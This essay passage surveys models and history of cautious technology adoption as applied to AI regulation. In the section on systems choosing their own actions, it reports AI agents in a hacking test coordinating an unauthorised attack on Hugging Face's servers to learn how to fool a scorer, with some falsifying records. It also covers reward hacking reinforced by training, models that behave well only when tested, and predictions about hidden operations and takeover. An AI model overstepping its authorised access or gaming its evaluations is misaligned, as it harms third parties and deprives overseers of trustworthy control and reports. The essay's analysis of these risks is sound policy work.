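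We can still estimate how often a warning would have to be right to justify caution. CCCEP puts the cost of cleaning up soil and sites polluted by PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, at €15 billion, and the cost of the EU's chemical safety rules at €2–4 billion over ten years. On those figures, the rules would break even if they had a 13 to 27 per cent chance of preventing one more disaster of that size. Counting damage to health, which the clean-up figure leaves out, would strengthen the case for the rules. But the cost of the rules may not include the value of useful chemicals that companies never developed because of them, and with AI, such lost benefits could be the largest drawback of caution.

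### A model in which waiting pays

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a mathematical model of this choice. In their model, every sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster, and the new one might lead to a disaster. They assume that:

- nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming;
- if one is coming, it arrives at a random time, however many sectors have switched;
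- it does more damage as the technology becomes more capable;
- some sectors that have switched can't switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the sectors that could do the least damage should switch first and the others should wait. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, sector $i$ should switch when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta_i-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

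The left side is this year's gain from switching, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are what the new and old technologies produce. On the right, $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the chance each year that it arrives if it is coming, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the lasting loss to a stuck sector, which is the old technology's output it gives up plus the amount by which the damage $\delta_i Q_N$ exceeds the new technology's output. The two technologies improve at rates $g_N$ and $g_O$, and $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future.

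The paper's numerical example assumes a 20 per cent initial chance of a disaster. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each sector has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck, and the yearly damage is one to five times the sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and people discount the future at 4 per cent a year. The table shows the best share of sectors to switch while no disaster has happened.

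| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Best share if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Best share if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should eventually spread more slowly, because the damage in a stuck sector grows with the technology and never ends. In the formula, a permanent loss equals $1/(\rho-g_N)$ times the first year's loss, which is about 71 times at the lower growth rate and 500 times at the higher one. This effect would be much smaller if people could repair the damage after 20 years.

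The long wait at the start also depends on assuming that the new technology is no better than the old one in year 0. If it starts out 25 per cent better and the formula stays the same, the safest sectors should begin to switch at once, and at the lower growth rate the last would switch about nine years sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman say the parameters are hugely uncertain, so the model supports switching in order of risk more strongly than it supports any particular number of years.

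Private firms would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about each sector. The paper's simpler proposal is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes high-risk ones wait until a set date. The paper compares this with the EU's AI law, which has stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and hiring.

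### If people learn only by using it

In the model, people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and objects that many harms appear only when people use a technology. If so, delaying adoption postpones the benefits without revealing those harms.

Suppose AI brings a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods, with a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage worth 4 in each. On average it loses 0.2 a period, so without further information nobody should adopt it. If a payoff in the second period counts for 0.9 of one in the first, the options have these values:

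| Choice in the first period | If people can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt everywhere, which reveals any harm | 0.43 | −0.38 |
| Trial on 5% of users that reveals any harm | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Trial on 5% of users that reveals nothing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wait, while laboratory tests reveal any harm | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If people can stop using a technology, even adopting it everywhere is better than never trying it. They lose a little on average in the first period, but then keep the technology only if it is harmless. By Gans's payoff equation, with these numbers, adopting it everywhere is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 39 per cent. If people learned nothing from use, the limit would be 25 per cent.

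The small trial isn't part of Gans's main result. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who adopt the technology, so when adoption is reversible, the best choice is always for everyone to adopt it or for no one to. Gans does recommend trials in a 2024 Oman Observer column, *The right way to regulate AI*, where he cites both of Midgley's products. He prefers small experiments to a pause and wants institutions to make AI adoption easier to reverse.

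In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) make trials central to regulation. The regulator either allows a release or first requires a test on a limited group, then decides whether to permit a wider release. They prefer this to taxes because developers may be more optimistic than the public, and the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs. As an example of a limited release, they cite Anthropic's April 2026 decision to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model.

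### Which AI harms a trial would reveal

A trial is better than delay only if it can detect the harm. The study of 252 men in Ohio, a limited trial of leaded petrol, lasted a few months and checked for obvious poisoning. It didn't examine children, so it missed the slow damage to them. A trial of CFCs in one city would have shown that they made refrigerators safer, but not that they damaged the ozone layer.

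A trial can also be too small to include a rare harm. If a harm affects a fraction $p$ of users, a trial with $n$ users has a $1-(1-p)^n$ chance of including at least one case. A trial with 10,000 users would almost certainly include a case of a harm that affects one person in 1,000, but would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that affects one in 100,000. Among 800 million users, the rarer harm would affect 8,000 people. Researchers would also have to recognise that AI caused a case, which is hard if the harm is a condition that is already common, such as depression.

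Gans adds that researchers can find only direct effects in a laboratory. They may learn that AI makes students' work harder to assess, but not how teachers and students will adapt over several years. A small trial has the same weakness, as the table suggests.

| Possible harm | Would a limited trial reveal it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors in a medical tool | Yes, if independent staff check the results | Trials in several hospitals |
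| Serious harm to one user in 100,000 | Probably not | Incident reports after release |
| Loss of skill over ten years | No, it would end too soon | Regular tests of people working without AI |
| Lower wages or less trust in the news | No, too few people would be using it | Releasing it in some regions before others |
| Help for criminals | Only partly, since trial users are often carefully chosen | Experts who try to misuse it before release |
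| A model that behaves well only during tests | Not reliably | Security that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour |

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. A trial on the developer's servers is therefore fairly reversible at first, though less so once, for example, a hospital has stopped training its staff to work without the model. Gans's argument suits models released this way, while Acemoglu and Lensman's suits models with published weights and any system that might spread by itself.

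Both models also treat the technology as one thing that is either harmful or not, so a year without harm always counts as evidence that it is safe. But AI developers replace a system while people are still learning about it. Ten years without a disaster would show that the AI systems of those years were fairly safe in the ways people used them, but would be much weaker evidence about a far more capable successor. An approval should therefore cover a particular system and set of uses, and expire when either changes substantially. People who don't profit from the product should run the tests, because leaded petrol was used and studied for 40 years before the public learned of the harm it was doing.

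## Whether competitors can hold back a useful technology

Independent tests and limited approvals take time, and a developer that skips them may get ahead of one that doesn't. Many people therefore doubt that caution can last. The strong claim is that societies that adopt a powerful technology outcompete those that refuse it, so every refusal eventually fails. If so, a country or company that holds back from advanced AI only lets someone else build it.

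Scholars call this technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people shape technology. They rarely mean it as a compliment.

### How competition could remove the choice

Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, and was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when 80,000 Hours interviewed him. He recalls that some writers of the 1960s to 1980s described technology almost as a being with a will of its own. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people serve as cogs. Dafoe drops the will but keeps the question of why history so often seems to ignore what people want. He separates several ideas that critics tend to lump together:

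- Technological politics: people build their aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters.
- Technological momentum: money already spent keeps a system going, as in American cities laid out for cars. This is close to lock-in.
- Unintended consequences: the political theorist Langdon Winner feared that people would drift from one unplanned effect to the next, with nobody steering.
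- Competition: rivals punish those who don't adopt what works.

Dafoe attributes the adoption of new technology mainly to competition. A new technology only opens a door, he says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore an invention at first, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others have to copy it or lose resources to that group. Eventually, most of the ways of life that remain are those that include it.

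Wars are rare, so a historian who studies one town for ten years may never see this pressure. Dafoe answers that people anticipate it. Governments copy a rival's weapons before that rival defeats them, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. A government that fears defeat may buy the same guns as one that admires military greatness, and Dafoe accepts that people could explain the purchase by ideology instead.

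The theory also leaves open how long refusal can last. Suppose that adopters start with 1 per cent of the combined output of adopters and refusers, and that their economy grows faster by $d$ a year. They reach half of the total after

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{d}$$

years, which is about 460 years if $d$ is 1 percentage point and 46 years if it is 10. Faster growth alone can therefore leave refusers centuries to live as they like, and they don't even become poorer. They are in trouble much sooner if the adopters use their wealth to coerce them.

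The Amish, who refuse cars and mains electricity, show how much depends on coercion. They live among some of the heaviest users of technology on earth, and their numbers have roughly doubled every 20 years. They can do this because American law protects their land and nobody has tried to conquer them. So refusal is hardest to sustain when:

- adopters gain a lot, and gain it quickly;
- they can reach the refusers and want something from them;
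- no stronger power protects the refusers;
- the refusers can't catch up once they see the danger.

AI companies meet most of these conditions, since a developer with a weaker model can lose customers within weeks. States meet them less clearly. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks claims about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics.

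### Perry's arrival in Japan

Dafoe's main evidence is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 until the 1860s. In his account, they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how. This lasted about 200 years, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon.

*Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Dartmouth English professor Noel Perrin, popularized the first half of this story. Perrin drew almost the opposite lesson, that Japan had shown people can give up a weapon. The Nippon Foundation quotes him recommending Japan's example to a world trying to control nuclear arms. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*a giant step back*, 1979) doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal country, during a long peace, could prove so much.

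The larger problem is that the Japanese didn't give up their guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, reports that Japanese historians have dismissed Perrin's claim because neither the facts nor the archives support it. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. Villagers on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836. They used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops.

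The shoguns did control who could make guns, and they paid some gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they produced any. Orders fell once the civil wars were over. The city of Sakai, a centre of the trade, had 67 gunsmiths in 1695 and only about 20 by 1715. Japan kept its guns but did little to improve them, probably because it had nobody to fight. That fits Dafoe's mechanism well, since without competition there was no pressure to innovate. But Japan didn't refuse a useful weapon, so its history can't show what happens to a society that does.

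The second half of the story is better established, though less simple than it sounds. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Commodore Matthew C. Perry and the Opening of Japan*, Perry had orders from March 1852 to establish diplomatic relations, delivered the president's request for a treaty in July 1853, and got the treaty when he returned with a larger force in 1854. Dafoe adds that when the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, Perry said he would bring more.

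Other Western countries had already approached Japan before Perry, and EBSCO's *Perry Opens Japan to Western Trade* describes a significant debate among Japan's rulers at the time about opening the country. The historian Smith, in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, treats as a myth the familiar story that Perry opened an isolated, despotic country. Perry may have influenced when Japan opened more than whether it opened.

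Within 15 years a revolution had replaced the shogunate, and the new Meiji government set out to learn all it could from Western industry. This is good evidence that a large technological gap makes isolation very harmful, but not that the gap determines how a country responds. Koyama and colleagues (2018) point out that China faced the same growing Western threat but carried out much more limited reforms. As a result, China lost a war to Japan in 1895. Competition did harm the slower country, but only after decades in which its rulers could have chosen differently.

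Japan's choice also lasted as long as it did because invaders had to cross the sea. Geography gives no such protection against a rival's software, although a rival with better software still needs some way to use it against you.

### The constructivists' reply

Social constructivists study how people came to make and adopt particular technologies, and they find choice and accident throughout. Early bicycle makers, for example, disagreed about what a bicycle was for, and nobody could have known at the start which design would win. In the archives, constructivists find managers and engineers with their own interests rather than an impersonal "Machine". Many also object to technological determinism on moral grounds, arguing that calling a technology inevitable excuses whoever builds it. Dotson (2015) says that scholars recognise determinism's antidemocratic slant well, and asks how citizens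 come to believe that some technologies are unavoidable.

Dafoe replies that the two sides are looking at different scales. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown rocks, and who laugh at a colleague for claiming that the moon moves the sea. The colleague is right about tides even if she can't yet explain how the moon causes them. Constructivists would make the same mistake as the scientists who laughed if they dismissed long-run patterns because individual decisions look free. He also worries that giving people a naive idea of what they can change may lead them to focus their effort where the system is most resistant to change.

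Even when a theory is right about large-scale trends, individual accounts of them can be wrong. Another of Dafoe's examples is British electricity, which he says local companies supplied until the Second World War made the cost excessive and the country adopted a national grid. But Parliament passed the law creating the grid in 1926, and the grid was working by the mid-1930s. *Guns and Government* (2017), which compares the effects of gunpowder in Europe and Japan, suggests that determinism wins popular debates partly because it is simple and clear, while its critics have never agreed on an alternative explanation.

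AI policy mostly deals with a scale between the two, that of a few companies over the next ten years. Even if somebody is nearly certain to build advanced AI this century, it may still be open whether they do it in 2028 or 2040, and with what safeguards. Dafoe argues that a breakthrough in AI can't come before computing is cheap enough, and is unlikely to come much later, because by then any doctoral student can try it. That limits the range of possible dates, but a few years within that range could matter a great deal to people trying to make the technology safe.

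Believing that a technology is inevitable can also make it so. If every developer builds a dangerous system only because it expects the others to, each is right about the others, yet all of them might have stopped if they had expected the others to stop. The competition is real, but its outcome depends on what the developers believe about one another.

Even if people can't stop a technology, they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He supports this approach for AI safety but acknowledges that someone has to see two workable paths before others do and predict where each leads, and that the market may already reward much of the work. He guesses that without researchers motivated by safety, some of the methods that make today's AI assistants behave well might have arrived about two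 years later. The most useful safety work is therefore work that commercial incentives wouldn't lead companies to do in time.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off.

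In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and researchers would still not attempt the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them at the end of the decade, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than feared.

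Asilomar is a counterexample to the claim that competitors never hold back, because biologists compete fiercely to publish first. But they only postponed some experiments for about seven months and then went ahead with precautions, so nobody lost much by waiting. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders mostly knew each other, and a scientist who cheated risked losing grants and reputation. Hardly any money was at stake yet, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded only in 1976.

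AI developers now have tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and no funder like the NIH can cut them all off at once. The Asilomar precedent therefore supports a fairly modest proposal, pausing named experiments briefly while people write rules for them. It is weak evidence that an industry would give up something its customers already pay for.

### Tempting technologies that people left alone

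*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives more examples, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate). The most striking is embryo editing, which many countries have avoided without any treaty, even though it might give them healthier or more capable citizens. A Chinese scientist did edit the embryos of twin girls born in 2018, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

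Restraint isn't always wise. Grace also lists vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. American regulators forbade human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

The list shows that people don't always build whatever is useful and possible. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument, because almost nothing on it would soon help those who adopted it defeat those who refused. A government that edited embryos would have to wait at least 20 years for the children to grow up, and a country would lose nothing to its rivals by refusing to clone people.

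Weapons are a harder test of whether competitors can hold back. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States was no weaker for this, largely because it had nuclear weapons, which are far more dependable than biological ones. The case shows that a country can give up a weapon its rival keeps if it has a better one.

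### Nuclear weapons

The bomb is a case in which competitors knew that the technology gave a decisive advantage. (Its makers intended its destructive power, but it also had effects that they didn't intend. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The outcry helped bring about a ban on tests in the atmosphere in 1963.)

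Physicists tried restraint before the bomb existed. After the discovery of fission in 1938, Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their results secret. In her review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz cites a study that found his campaign had limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its far stricter secrecy.

The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme first. Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz also cites the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

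The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required less. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had the bomb promised to work towards disarmament. One of the works Hatz reviews argues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everybody else.

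In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason so few countries have the bomb. The United States promised to protect many countries that could have built one, and it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. But dozens of governments have gone without the most powerful weapon ever made for more than half a century, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. It is consistent with the weaker claim, since many of those governments had a protector.

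The NPT did much less to restrain the leading nuclear powers. The American stockpile had already peaked in 1967, but the Soviet one kept growing, and the world's total peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. This suggests that the countries leading in AI may agree to keep dangerous systems from others long before they agree to limit their own.

Hatz sorts the literature into four areas: early attempts at control, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The table lists some of the lessons researchers draw from the nuclear record and some they reject or doubt.

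| Nuclear precedent | What researchers borrow | What they reject or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime secrecy | Early warnings from scientists | Relying on secrecy to win time for safety work |
| The Baruch Plan | Bold proposals can get a serious hearing after a shock | Plans that lock in one country's lead |
| Mutual assured destruction | Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening the AI infrastructure behind it | Calling all competition in AI an arms race |
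| The NPT | Sharing benefits with countries that accept limits | A club of advanced countries that shuts out the rest |
| Arms control inspections | Keeping track of chips | Expecting to verify software as easily as warheads |
| Safety rules for power stations | Making developers show that risks are below a set limit, report incidents and carry insurance | Copying the rules unchanged for systems nobody can see inside |

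The most optimistic work is on domestic safety rules, where rivalry is least of a problem because a government can enforce its rules on every company in its territory, so no domestic competitor gains by ignoring them. Deterrence seems the least reliable of the ideas borrowed from past technologies. Both Cold War superpowers could recognise a nuclear attack, but it is unclear how a government would know that a rival was close to a decisive lead in AI, or that a failure in its own data centre was sabotage.

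### The pauses and agreements of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is an especially clear example of Dafoe's mechanism, because the company's own rules now explicitly account for pressure from rivals.

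Six months later developers did pause. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

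So companies in a fierce race can hold back, at least briefly, and cancelling a release presumably costs them real money. But the August pauses were short. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run resumed. Rivals did not wait during the September pause. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

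The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that ignores its instructions and breaks into other people's computers is a bad product, and it exposes its maker to lawsuits and investigations. Leaded petrol, by contrast, worked well for the people who bought it, and its makers sold it for decades. The events of 2026 show that a developer will hold back a system it can't control. They are little evidence of whether one would hold back a system that obeyed its customers perfectly but harmed everyone else.

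In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a slowdown across the industry wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models. Employees have also written a letter on pacing, which may influence their managers but can't bind a rival company.

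A pause works only if every company keeps to it, so one reluctant company can undermine it. If each of five developers has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pause, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five keep it is about 59 per cent. With 20 developers, it is about 12 per cent. In practice the choices aren't independent, and each company that breaks the promise gives the others a reason to break it too.

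A government can make companies more likely to keep a promise to hold back by punishing those that break it, but the American government hasn't done so. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, 2026). Auditors could still be useful, because a company is more likely to wait if it can check that its rivals are waiting too. But the accord includes no commitment to slow down, and on the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

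Companies bound by one country's rules also have to compete with foreign rivals. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Research on nuclear safety cooperation in Hatz's review suggests that such talks will be easiest when they cover simple measures. Helping a rival with complex safety technology takes close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets.

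The nearest nuclear precedent is probably the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline did not limit either country's weapons. Both governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for almost two more decades.

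## How advanced AI differs from the historical cases

Some proposed differences between AI and past technologies make AI easier to manage, and others make it harder. For example, the hotline was for weapons that stay in their silos until somebody launches them, whereas AI agents have already attacked a company that nobody told them to attack.

### Systems that choose their own actions

An AI agent chooses its actions, in the sense relevant here, if it picks steps its developers never specified and changes them when something gets in its way. It can do this without being conscious or malicious. The best evidence so far that agents do this is what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

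OpenAI reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could break into software. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have no solution.

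On 8 July, an agent stuck on a task left a request for help where other agents could read it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that later exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. About 95 per cent of them were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

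Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

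The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned that it served the goal. When another hesitated to do real harm, a third told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records falsified by agents, mostly as small, obvious tests. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

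The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was typical. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so the attack probably wasn't an isolated incident.

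The speed with which AI agents can recover from a fix weakens Mokyr's lesson that people usually manage to correct the harm their inventions do, as they did with lead and asbestos. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI closed one security hole and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe an earlier message board that agents had been using. Agents in the next round of tests set up a new one the same day, whereas Australia's rabbits took years to become resistant to the myxoma virus.

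Rabbits spread across a continent without aiming to. They adapt over generations, and one that gets through a fence can't explain to the others how it did so, whereas the agents shared their discoveries and divided up the work. But like doctors who breed resistant bacteria by prescribing antibiotics, AI developers can reinforce a harmful trait without choosing to. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced it. Developers can change what their training rewards, but they first have to notice what it is rewarding.

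The best reply is that the agents were only trying very hard to do their task. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, OpenAI set impossible tasks, turned down the safeguards, and left the machines connected to other systems. The agents also didn't fight being switched off. Many of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside ended their runs, and when Hugging Face cut off the rest, some simply waited. (They may have had no warning, so this is weak evidence about how they would respond to a shutdown they saw coming.)

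This reply is a good reason to doubt that the agents wanted power, but the historical lesson still doesn't hold, because a system that treats safeguards as obstacles is hard to correct whatever its goal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more alarmed. She wrote in a personal essay that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier, though nobody has a way to measure that distance. She also expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That prediction is more useful because it has a date by which it can be checked.

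### How quickly the technology itself changes

AI's abilities may improve faster than people can study them and respond. This is separate from how fast people adopt AI, since a technology can spread quickly without changing much itself.

METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. In January, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months after METR's November update, and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. The last column of the table covers four years, the time between the first warning about CFCs and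 the first American limit on them.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times | About 460 times |
| METR's revised tasks, January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times | About 2,300 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | About 10,000 times |

Growth of 10,000 times would turn a week's work into about 200 years' work. Such a large result is a reason to distrust a four-year extrapolation, but it also shows how much could change in the time that a fast response took in the 1970s.

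The measurements have known weaknesses. When METR changed its tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The margins of error are also wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The horizon falls to about 70 minutes for tasks the model completes 80 per cent of the time, and a hospital would want a success rate much higher than 80 per cent. According to Newsroom America, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

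Naam makes the best case that AI is not advancing rapidly. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete in the company's internal work, at 80 per cent success, grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may give harder jobs to better models, which would hold down the success rate. Still, his data are closer to ordinary work than any benchmark is.

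The fast pace of change in AI weakens the lesson that people can study a technology in use before deciding how to manage it. CFC molecules were the same in 1974 as in 1930, but a two-year study of an AI model may appear after most people have stopped using that model. This would be a problem even if progress were several times slower than METR's figures suggest.

### Machines that replace thinking

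Past machines mostly replaced muscle or helped people think, and displaced workers could move to jobs that needed human judgement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that every earlier technology complemented thinking, while AI emulates it. That is a little too strong, because electronic machines replaced people who were employed as "computers" to do calculations. Those workers could still do other mental work, but the worry is that AI could eventually do all of that as well.

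The best-known version of this argument compares people with horses. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, of the Hoover Institution, presents it in four steps:

1. For about 6,000 years, as human technology improved, people needed more horses.
2. Railways replaced horses over long distances, but they increased traffic so much that people needed even more horses for short trips.
3. By about 1920, engines could do almost everything that horses did, so economic growth no longer created work for them.
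4. Growing feed for them used land that had become more valuable for other purposes, so their numbers fell, although people were fond of them.

The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at more than 25 million in about 1920 and had fallen to about 3 million by 1970.

The cotton gin mechanised one step of cotton production and increased demand for enslaved labour to grow and pick the crop. Similarly, people who warned that canals, railways or bicycles would replace the horse were wrong for decades, although horses were eventually replaced. Rising demand for human labour today is therefore weak evidence about what will happen if machines can do every step.

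Economists often answer the concern that AI will replace workers with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This guarantees people something useful to do, but not a wage they can live on. A horse could still pull a cart in 1950, but the work was worth less than its feed. If an AI system costs $c$ an hour to run and does the work of $k$ people, nobody has a reason to pay a person more than $c/k$ an hour for that work. For example, if the system costs \$20 an hour and does the work of ten people, the limit is \$2 an hour.

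A stronger reply is that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. People whose wages collapse could live on savings, shares or public payments, and could vote for the taxes to fund those payments. People also decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas horses' owners decided how many foals to breed.

This is a good reply if people stay in control of AI, but it depends on how property is distributed. Someone without savings has only the vote for protection, and voters in a poor country can't easily tax a company in a rich one. Governments have also listened to workers partly because they needed their labour and military service, and they might listen less if machines supplied both. The reply doesn't address Lowenstein's main fear, AI with goals of its own, because property and votes protect people only from those who obey the law.

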